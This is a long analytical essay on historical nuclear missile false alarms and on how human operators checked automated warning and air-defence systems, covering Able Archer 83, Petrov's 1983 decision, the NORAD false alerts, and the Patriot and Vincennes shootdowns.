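The search began in 1981, when Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and later the Soviet leader, told a KGB conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. KGB stations and allied services received lists of things to look for. Some were sensible, such as unusual maintenance of nuclear missiles or troops being issued protective suits. Others included crowded government car parks, officials all leaving a dinner at once, blood drives, mass slaughter of livestock and valuable paintings being moved. A country preparing for nuclear war might well do several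 of these things, but all of them also happen for other reasons.

None of the KGB political officers working on RYaN in London believed that an attack was imminent. But Moscow wanted a report every two weeks, even when there was no news, so they sent what they could find. When they reported a local campaign for blood donors, headquarters singled out that report for praise. In March 1984 the station took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". KGB reports did not usually name specific sources, so readers in Moscow could not easily tell that this one came from a newspaper.

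The Board describes the result as a self-reinforcing cycle in which worried leaders demanded reports, grew more worried when they read them, and demanded more. Similar reports from several capitals could also have looked like independent confirmation, even though Moscow's own list of questions had prompted them all. The newspaper cable came too late to affect Able Archer, but by the summer of 1983 two London officers were already complaining that Moscow was wrong about American plans. They suspected that the station's own alarmist reports were partly to blame.

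According to the Board, the KGB started running the computer program in 1979 to compare Soviet and American power. It held 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data, based on what the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War, and about 200 people kept it up to date. American power was fixed at 100. A Soviet score of 60 counted as safe, 70 gave a comfortable margin, and 40 was the critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score had reportedly fallen to 45. According to a partly censored passage in the Board's report, the Soviet Union would attack within weeks of its score falling below 40, but the Board found no sign that the program was connected to any military plan.

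The program assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead. Even if that was right, a monthly comparison of national power could not show whether a particular NATO exercise was only an exercise, so the program could not have raised an alarm on November 8. It might still have made Soviet leaders more inclined to believe the worst. The Board suspected that they trusted it, partly because nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

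Miles doubts that RYaN was developed enough to influence anyone. Documents from East German archives describe it as a research project at a KGB institute. The services were still arguing over which signs to include, and did not settle the final list of 292 until 1986. In October 1983, about a month before Able Archer, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, considered RYaN a "burdensome waste of time".

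This is hard to reconcile with a program that had been sending monthly reports to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, since well before 1983. The two accounts may describe different things, since the KGB could have been running a database of 40,000 items measuring national power while it was still designing a list of 292 warning signs. The Board's information on the program is also difficult to check, because censors have removed the identity of the intelligence sources it came from.

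Miles has probably shown that no computer persuaded Moscow that war was coming in November 1983, but that does not mean RYaN was harmless. The search for signs of an attack did not need a finished computer system, and KGB stations were already collecting and sending reports that their own officers doubted.

### The view from the other side

More broadly, Miles objects that the case for danger relies on Gordievsky and on Western documents, which are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders thought. He found little alarm in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies. An East German military report accurately described the exercise's script in advance and explained that the escalation to nuclear war served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the world situation. The Czechoslovak report on the whole autumn series of exercises gave Able Archer little more than a page.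 Rainer Rupp, an East German spy at NATO headquarters, also reported no sign that NATO was preparing for war.

The Soviets also had a more direct check. According to Geli Batenin of the Soviet General Staff, they listened to the hourly test signal on the circuits NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and believed they would recognise a real order.

There is no sign of a crisis among the top Soviet leaders. When the Politburo met on November 15, just after the exercise, it discussed only domestic matters. It had held an emergency meeting the day after the Korean airliner went down, so it would presumably have met if it expected a nuclear attack. Andropov was gravely ill and away from the Kremlin, so advisers may have discussed the danger at his bedside, but his security detail recalled no emergency visits.

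Several Soviet officials later denied there had been a scare. Andrian Danilevich, the General Staff's chief adviser on nuclear doctrine, remembered "great tension" in 1983 but said nobody believed in an immediate threat of attack. Georgii Kornienko, the first deputy foreign minister, said the exercise had never come to his attention.

American intelligence had reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Implications of Recent Soviet Military-Political Activities* (1984) judged that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", mainly because Soviet forces as a whole had not prepared for war. It also reasoned that Moscow would not have limited the air alert to selected units if it had expected a NATO attack. Fritz Ermarth, who wrote the estimate, later said that the Soviets had been "just rattling their pots and pans".

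The small number of units on alert is good evidence that Moscow was not sure of an attack, because a government that expects a nuclear strike within days does not leave most of its forces at normal readiness. It is much weaker evidence that Moscow had ruled one out. Some intelligence officials suggested to the Board that the Soviets had been making careful defensive preparations without wanting to raise tensions, and a government doing that would alert a few exposed units and keep quiet about it. The Board added that American intelligence had not seen a force-wide Soviet alert since the Second World War, so the analysts were treating the absence of something they had never observed as a sign of calm.

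The estimate's details were also less confident than its conclusion. It acknowledged inadequate information about the Soviet leaders' state of mind, how they made decisions and how they interpreted American exercises. It also acknowledged that official propaganda might have spread anxiety through the military and the security services, which is similar to what the Board concluded six years later. According to the National Security Archive, the American government removed all mention of Able Archer from the version it gave to NATO.

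### Replies and problems with the evidence

William Casey, the director of central intelligence, gave an early answer to the theory that Soviet fear was propaganda. In a memorandum to Reagan in June 1984, one month after the estimate, he pointed out that the Soviets had taken burdensome measures. They had extended military service, called up more reservists and stopped lending army trucks and men for the harvest. A government that only wanted to frighten Western voters could have done so in less disruptive ways. But these measures mostly show that the Soviets feared the way things were going in those years, not that they feared an attack in one particular week of November.

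After Perroots's memorandum was released, Miles (2021) answered Jones, Hoffman and Kaplan in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*. He is right that the memorandum does not prove that the aircraft carried live nuclear weapons, but his reading of it is careless in places. He writes that the alert aircraft carried a jamming pod, when the suspicious detail was that a squadron had asked to leave the pod off. He also says that Perroots changed his mind because of Gordievsky's reporting, not because of new information about what the Soviets had done. But Perroots pointed to the December report on nuclear preparations in Poland, which Miles does not quote.

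The two sides also disagree about when the alert ended. Miles says it ended on November 9, the day the script turned nuclear, and argues that nobody who suspected a disguised attack would have relaxed at that point. That would be strong evidence if the date were certain. But the Board says the suspension of flying lasted until November 10 and the alert was over by November 11, when the exercise finished. If the Board's dates are right, the Soviets stayed ready through the most dangerous part of the script, as a worried force would.

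Gordievsky's telegram remains doubtful because nobody has produced a copy. Miles says that KGB officers in Washington did not remember seeing it, but the Board reports that it went to stations in Western Europe, so the Washington officers might never have received it. A better reason for caution is that KGB stations and headquarters exchanged all sorts of rumours, and senior officials may not have taken a mistaken report of an alert seriously. Even Gordievsky, in an interview for a later book that Miles cites, remembered the exercise as a sign of growing paranoia and "not a cause of urgent concern".

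The archives are also incomplete. Most KGB and Soviet military records are still closed, and the East German security service shredded many of its files in 1989. As the historian Vojtech Mastny has observed, it spared those that made its agents look competent and peace-loving. Rupp later claimed that the Soviets had been completely convinced that Able Archer was cover for a real strike, and that his handlers had asked him on November 9 whether one was coming. If that is true, the report that Miles cites as a sign of calm was an answer to an anxious question. But Rupp told this story after the war scare had become famous, which makes it less reliable.

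Soviet denials are just as hard to interpret. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, deputy chief of the General Staff in 1983, said he could not remember Able Archer but named Autumn Forge as one of the most dangerous NATO exercises. Since Able Archer was the last part of Autumn Forge, some officers who denied being worried about it may not have known it by that name.

The documents now available do not support the claim that Soviet leaders were about to strike first. Many well-placed people would have known about such a decision, so some trace of it should have appeared by now. The danger may still have been lower down, among air commanders with armed aircraft at 30 minutes' readiness, and the Politburo's minutes can't rule that out. An accident or a misread order there could have started a conflict that nobody in Moscow wanted, though no one knows how likely that was.

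### What was the advice worth?

On the Board's reading, Perroots's advice may have been extremely important. Soviet air units were ready to respond to an attack that might come out of an exercise, and a real American alert could have looked like the start of one. The only Soviet official who could probably authorise a nuclear launch at a moment's notice was seriously ill. The Board thought the situation could have become extremely dangerous if the Soviets had mistaken American actions for preparations for a real attack. If the Board was right, Perroots unknowingly removed one of the most likely causes of such a mistake.

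If Simon Miles is right, Soviet leaders were not expecting an attack, and their officers thought they would recognise a NATO order to launch one. In that case, far less depended on Leonard Perroots's decision not to raise the American alert level. If he had raised it, the Soviets would probably have raised theirs in response, and both sides would have stood down after a few expensive and unpleasant days.

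But nearly all of Miles's evidence describes what happened when Perroots's advice was followed. The East Germans were calm partly because NATO was following the script, which did not include a real alert at American bases. Gordievsky said that a false report of such an alert was what had alarmed the KGB. The Soviets could therefore have been calm about the exercise and still have reacted badly to an alert. Evidence that the world was not close to war in November 1983 does not establish that Minter could safely have raised the alert level.

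Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, largely accepts Miles's account and raises a related doubt about what we can learn from the episode. If Able Archer did not alarm Soviet leaders, its peaceful end is weak evidence that nuclear powers stay sensible when alarmed. Similarly, if Miles is right, Perroots gave sensible advice in a fairly easy case, so his advice is not much evidence of how officers behave when a mistake would start a war.

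The truth probably lies between the two readings. War was probably not close, but an American alert would have made it more likely, by an amount nobody can now estimate. No attack was coming, so readying aircraft for one would not have justified even a small increase in the chance of nuclear war. The advice was therefore valuable, even though it probably did not prevent a war.

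## What did people do when warning systems reported missiles that were not there?

On September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov rejected a machine's report of incoming missiles, which is what retellings credit Perroots with doing. In a few other well-documented cases, people also had to decide whether a missile warning was real. Nobody fired a nuclear weapon in any of these cases, and they are the best historical evidence for keeping a human in the loop. But people doubted the warnings for very different reasons, some of which would not help them recognize a different false alarm.

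### Petrov's five missiles

Petrov commanded the night shift at Serpukhov-15, a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked the output of the Soviet Union's new warning satellites. Shortly after midnight a siren went off and the screen showed a launch from an American missile base, followed by four more. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating.

The satellite had detected sunlight. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains how this could have happened. Cosmos 1382 was almost 32,000 kilometres up, with its sensor pointed at the American missile fields at a shallow angle across the edge of the earth. Soviet designers had chosen that angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight before it reached the sensor. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up. High clouds over the base could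 then have reflected sunlight towards the sensor, with little air above them to absorb it. The computer would have counted each new reflection as another launch. The clouds are an inference, but the explanation fits a change the Soviet Union apparently made the following year, when it began using a second satellite over the Atlantic to monitor the same fields from another angle.

Petrov said he reported the alarm as false, although many popular accounts say he kept it to himself. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he calls the duty officer at army headquarters and reports a system malfunction. "I reported the attack was false," he says in the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. He also described making such a report in a 2004 interview carried by the Sun Journal and in a 2015 conversation that became Time's *Stanislav Petrov, Russian Who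 Averted Nuclear War* (2017). NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States* says he decided not to report the alarm to his superiors, as does the opening of the BBC article.

Petrov might not have been able to keep the alert from his superiors by staying silent. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000), it had already gone automatically to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues think this is possible, because Petrov seems to have remembered the staff calling him for more information. If so, his superiors probably had both the automatic alert and Petrov's contrary judgment, and had to decide which to believe.

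Stanislav Petrov decided the alarm was false within about three to five minutes; his accounts vary between interviews. He gave several reasons, the strongest being that the screen showed only five missiles. A country that starts a nuclear war wants to destroy the other side's missiles before they can be fired, which takes hundreds of warheads, so a real attack with five missiles was unlikely.

His other reasons are weaker. He told the BBC that the strength of the alert made him suspicious, since it had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks and he was not sure this was possible. But a real attack should produce a strong alert too. He also told GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) that he had resolved not to be the cause of World War III. That motive is admirable, but he would have had it even if the missiles had been real.

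It is less clear whether Petrov had a second sensor to rely on. In the BBC interview, he said a group of "satellite radar operators" told him they had registered no missiles. If they were watching the ground radars, their report meant very little, because the screens would still have been empty five minutes after a real launch. Forden and colleagues explain that those radars could detect warheads only once they rose over the horizon, with perhaps 15 minutes left before impact, while the satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning. GBH, however, reports that Petrov checked the readings from additional satellites and that they seemed to confirm the strike. He gave these interviews thirty years or more after the event, and the two accounts may be impossible to reconcile.

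Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. He said in the Sun Journal interview that he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure, yet he told his superiors in a firm voice that the alarm was false, so they did not hear his doubt. He also believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers without his civilian education, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the Soviet Union had no reliable human check that night, because the decision depended on who happened to be on duty.

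Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces and one of the three people who worked out the sunlight explanation, doubts that so much depended on Petrov. On his site, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), he argues that Soviet plans called for waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil, and that nobody would have launched on an alarm from the warning system, let alone one from just the satellites. The BBC, by contrast, reported that protocol called for immediate retaliation, and Bruce Blair called the incident the closest the world had come to accidental nuclear war.

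Podvig describes plans, which frightened leaders might not have followed. Still, a policy of waiting is a more reliable safeguard than one officer's hunch because it doesn't depend on who is on shift.

### Test data on live screens

On November 9, 1979, American screens showed an attack as large as a real first strike would be, so Petrov's best argument for doubting a warning would have failed. The warning appeared at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian headquarters inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes what looked unmistakably like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

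NORAD was testing software on the same computers that handled live warnings, and a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the operational displays. It looked realistic because people had written it to be. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had been turned down for lack of funds. After four months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that investigators could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, although newspapers had reported that somebody loaded the wrong tape.

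Harold Brown, the defence secretary, told President Carter that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was false and began the procedures for a mass raid (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). But within sixty seconds, he said, officers at the Pentagon's National Military Command Center and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) had noticed that something was wrong. At the time, SAC ran the country's bombers and land-based missiles.

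These officers did not need unusual insight to recognize the false warning, because the warning satellites and some of the radars sent data straight to them as well as through NORAD's computers. The satellites were working normally and showed no launches. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars that should have been tracking them had detected none. Senior officers joined a threat assessment conference, the last step before a call that would include the president, and concluded in less than six minutes that the warning was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counted until NORAD said it was confident that no attack was under way.

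In the meantime, ten fighters had taken off, as had the president's airborne command post, without him aboard. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered higher alert measures for any nuclear forces. Brown had reason to sound reassuring, but he was writing within two weeks of the alarm to a president who could check his account.

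Brown concluded that the system "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". This is fair, but the officers at SAC and the Pentagon were in that position because they had a connection to the sensors that bypassed NORAD's computer.

### Twos instead of zeros

Brown also assured Carter that new rules on test computers had eliminated the chance of a repeat. The rules may well have done so, but seven months later NORAD sent out false warnings for an unrelated reason.

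Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the false alerts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains that NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were open. These messages used the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip in a communications device began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random.

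The first errors, on May 28, 1980, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on them. Then, at about 2:26 in the morning on June 3, the display at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, the count jumped from 2 to 200, and six minutes after the first false reading it had reached 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by the early-warning radars. After twelve minutes the Pentagon's screens began to show 200 missiles. A little later they showed 220 land-based missiles as having already landed, although real impacts would presumably have been noticed.

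NORAD's own screens showed no missiles because its display got the data by another route. When SAC's officers telephoned to ask about the missiles, NORAD's staff could say that they saw none, but they could not see what their computer was sending out.

Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts had decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different things on their screens. The first reason was the lack of independent confirmation. The other two depended more on people who knew what an attack should look like, although a fairly simple program could also have compared the screens.

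The automatic check that NORAD installed after June 3 could not replace the officers. It was meant to catch a repeat of that day's error, but it missed the error when it came back on June 6. SAC's display showed 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and an alternate command post's showed 2,020. The officers again recognised the warning as false.

But both times, within minutes of the first false reading, SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Its duty officer had instructions to do this on any indication of an attack, which left little room for judgment at that step. After these false alarms, SAC told the duty officer to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions. Hart and Goldwater defended the engine starts as prudent, because bombers on the ground have very few minutes to escape and many more decisions must follow before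 they attack anything. This is true, but the engine starts still carried a danger similar to the one in Minter's question to Perroots. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with their own and set off a chain reaction, a defence official would not rule it out.

Officers had already recognized the June 3 alarm as false when it led to a new alert. The duty officer at the Pentagon called a threat assessment conference, largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This automatically prompted the Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for takeoff. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming and, according to the National Security Archive, stayed up for several hours.

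At least one senior official apparently did not doubt the warning. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member, later recounted what Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had told him. Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to say that 250 Soviet missiles were in the air. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back, and asked Odom to confirm that the Strategic Air Command was launching its planes. Odom called again to say there were 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski was within a minute of phoning Carter when Odom rang once more and told him that no other warning system showed a launch.

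The National Security Archive's 2012 account places these calls in November 1979, but Kimball dates them to June 3, 1980. The June date fits better because that alarm began in the middle of the night and SAC's screens showed 2,020 missiles. The published story is second-hand and may have been embellished. If it is roughly accurate, the adviser believed the attack was real and was about to wake the president when a second source stopped him.

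People who studied these events disagreed about how dangerous they were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that in no way could one say the United States had been close to unleashing nuclear war. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, wrote in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in later testimony (GAO, 1985) it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both views can be true, because nobody was near to ordering a nuclear strike, but people did take military steps in response to an attack that a circuit had falsely reported.

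### How often people had to decide

Most false warnings never reached that stage. Hart and Goldwater counted the conferences that American command posts held to discuss sensor data, and their figures are among the few public ones of this kind.

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats to North America | 78 | 69 |
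| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

Duty officers were therefore holding nearly seven routine conferences a day and about two a week on possible attacks. GAO lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on June 6, 1980. Hart and Goldwater count only four, which is more likely to be right because Brown's memorandum mentions only the lower-level display conference that day.

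Two of the four threat conferences were caused by real objects, not faulty computers. In October 1979, a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon picked up an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a submarine-launched missile. This was probably the alarm described in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, after which Odom told Brzezinski that he had wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that the area one of them might hit included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

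The March case is easy to overlook because no equipment failed. The sensors correctly detected a launch, and people had to work out that it was harmless.

### A research rocket and a text message

On January 25, 1995, Russian radar detected what looked like a missile fired by an American submarine. It was a large research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks before, but the notice had not reached the radar crew.

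Petrov's argument about numbers did not settle the matter, even though there was only one rocket, because Russian planners had considered the possibility that an attack would begin with a single warhead exploding at high altitude to blind their radars. The warning went all the way to President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Doubt about the warning therefore depended on having time to collect more radar data. Specialists disagree about how serious the incident was, and some suspect that Yeltsin exaggerated his part.

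A person caused the false alarm in Hawaii on January 13, 2018. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill at the change of shift, playing a recorded message that included both the word "exercise" and the phrase "this is not a drill". One officer thought the message was real. He chose the live alert from a menu and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt. At 8:07 a.m., phones across the state received a warning of an incoming ballistic missile.

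No sensor had detected anything, and officials established within minutes that there was no missile. The correction still took 38 minutes to reach people's phones, partly because the agency had no message prepared for cancelling an alert. The public alert had no connection to nuclear forces, so it could not have launched anything. But the human in the loop did not help, because asking someone to confirm an alert is useless when they sincerely believe the missile is real. Other officers on the shift understood that it was a drill, so the agency's later rule requiring a second officer to agree would probably have prevented the alert.

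### What a clean record can prove

Leaving Hawaii aside, people handled all of these warnings without firing a nuclear weapon. It is tempting to infer that they almost always will.

The arithmetic is less comforting. Let *p* be the chance that people mishandle a serious false alarm badly enough to launch. If *n* such alarms are independent and comparable, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95 percent upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives

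*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The limit is about 45 percent with five alarms and about 26 percent with ten. Lowering it to 1 percent would take 299 alarms without a failure.

The true rate was almost certainly much lower than 45 percent, because a launch would have needed several more people to make mistakes after the first one. This argument depends on how the system works, since five good outcomes alone are too few to distinguish an excellent human check from a fairly bad one.

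Counting all 147 conferences on possible threats in Hart and Goldwater's figures, instead of just five cases, lowers the limit to about 2 percent. But command posts were holding 98 such conferences a year, so even 2 percent would allow about two disasters annually. Most of these cases were probably much easier than the famous ones. A Pentagon background paper published by the National Security Archive describes duty officers quickly dismissing Soviet test launches because the missiles were generally flying in harmless directions. Even hundreds of such dismissals are weak evidence of how officers would respond if the screen showed a full attack.

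Even the serious cases are hard to compare. In June 1980 the displays contradicted each other and in places made no sense. In 1979 the screens showed a coherent attack, but sensor data immediately contradicted it. Petrov's warning was coherent and, by some of his accounts, no sensor data clearly contradicted it. That makes his the hardest of the American and Soviet cases, and he thought the odds that the warning was real were 50-50. None of the alarms came during a war or a crisis as severe as the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the American alarms might have ended worse if relations had been tenser or if the Soviet Union had happened to be testing missiles at the same time.

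The cases are not independent either. The alarms of June 3 and June 6 came from the same device, and many of the same people dealt with them. Officers also learn from earlier alarms. NORAD launched fighters in 1979 but not in June 1980, perhaps because the first alarm had made it more careful. Such learning makes later alarms safer, so a string of successes partly reflects one lesson. But officers can also learn to take alarms too lightly. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote after the 1979 alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

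An alarm that led to an all-out nuclear war would probably have left few people to study it, so historians will find no such war in the record, however risky the period was. If a mistaken launch had ended after a few explosions, though, survivors would certainly have recorded it. The clean record is therefore reasonable evidence that small nuclear mistakes were unlikely, but much weaker evidence that the largest ones were.

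Secrecy also distorts the record. The Petrov incident stayed secret for about ten years, and the false warning of May 28, 1980, for more than thirty. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers, though its spokesmen thought such data appeared two or three times a year. Including the missing cases could make people look better if most were dull, or worse if most were embarrassing.

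Every one of these warnings was false, so the record does not show whether the same people would have recognised a real one. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause a real one "to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers who had handled erroneous data so well could also have handled a real attack that began with erroneous data. Nobody could answer them, because no warning system has ever had to detect a real nuclear missile attack.

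## How have operators performed when checking automated air defences and AI-selected targets?

Nobody has ever fired a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm, so examples of a human check failing to prevent a mistaken launch come from conventional air defence. Its crews do a similar job to early-warning officers, deciding within minutes whether an object on a screen is a threat, and they have sometimes killed people who were no threat. Inquiries have established in some detail what these crews saw, how long they had and why they fired.

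### A British jet that looked like a missile

The Patriot is an American air defence system whose radar and computer track aircraft and missiles and guide interceptors towards them. An operator must approve before it can fire in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

Early on March 23, 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, reports that the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They queried the object using IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that prompts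 an aircraft for a coded reply, and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and chose to do so.

The computer recognised missiles partly by how they flew. Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its airfield met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

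The missing IFF reply must have looked like confirmation, but there were two innocent reasons for it. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that the cockpit instruments did not reveal. The battery could have tried a simpler code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The computer already counted a missing reply as one of the signs of a hostile missile, so an operator who treated the symbol and the missing reply as separate evidence was counting the same fact twice.

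The crew could not easily check with anyone else because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had to rely on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The American investigation found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and concluded that the crew had followed the rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes, along with training that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

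### An order to get ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders left the Patriot batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby so that a person could take a second look before anything fired, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the US Army's study of Patriot crews after the war.

On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at a battalion command post gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, and only the standby setting was keeping them from firing. A launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

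Hawley blames the false track on electromagnetic interference. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate "ghost tracks" of ballistic missiles. According to *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries reported the incoming missile. A news report kept in the AI Incident Database adds that the command centre then also labelled the jet's path as a missile track. The director apparently had several units agreeing, but if the radars were interfering with each other, they shared a cause of error and their agreement was not independent confirmation.

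The official summary seems to differ from Hawley's account on whether the staff meant to fire. It says they had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that they did. If so, they took a second look and were fooled. If Hawley is right, they never took a second look, because the step that was supposed to come before it set off the launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because he could have aborted the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight bias.

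### How the Army came to trust the Patriot

Crews had reason to trust the Patriot. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that they had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and had almost certainly destroyed at least eight. They also engaged the two friendly aircraft, so nine of their eleven engagements were correct. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days. The Board thought the largely automatic procedures would suit a heavy missile attack but were poorly suited to airspace with so many friendly aircraft.

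Engineers adapted the logic of the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little else to hit. When the Army first fielded the Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on to engage Iraqi Scud missiles. Hawley writes that the Army came home "very full of itself" about the Patriot, then staffed it with less experienced crews and cut their training. By 2002, automatic engagement was the default in official guidance.

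Hawley had warned about this in a 1992 paper. After the shootdowns, one of the Army's own investigators told him that the paper had predicted everything. The rules required "positive human control", but nobody had defined the term, and in Hawley's experience officials accepted little more than "a warm body" at the controls. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

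*Machine Failing* traces the main cause back to how the Pentagon bought the software. Contractors wrote it to fixed specifications, and soldiers tried it only after it had become too expensive to change. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, similarly argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in the field. The IFF failures are good evidence for this, because they had turned up in many exercises before the war. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix them.

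Design can't be the whole explanation, because commanders chose automatic mode and the Army chose to shorten the training. With better training, the director might have remembered what "ready" would do, although a better-designed system would not have fired on an order to prepare.

More scepticism from operators would not have prevented every Patriot failure, because in at least one case they had no wrong answer on the screen to question. In February 1991, a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia lost track of a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The cause was a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix, but had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

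### Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's automated air defence system. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were already fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier. They took the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and reported that it was descending towards them. The official investigation, the Fogarty report, found that the aircraft was climbing and that Aegis had supplied correct data. The Navy and Congress mainly blamed human error under stress. They thought the crew had expected an attack and misread the evidence to fit, an error known as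 "scenario fulfilment".

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) treats the Vincennes shootdown as a case of bias against automation, because Aegis gave correct information and the crew did not believe it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further and uses it as an example of algorithm aversion, which would make it the opposite of the Patriot shootdowns.

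But the crew may not have knowingly rejected anything. The display showed the airliner's altitude but not whether the plane was climbing or descending. To find out, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the 1970s, recalled "literally screaming" at his boss to get a rate-of-change indicator added. Some accounts suggest that the crew mistook the shrinking distance to the aircraft for a falling altitude.

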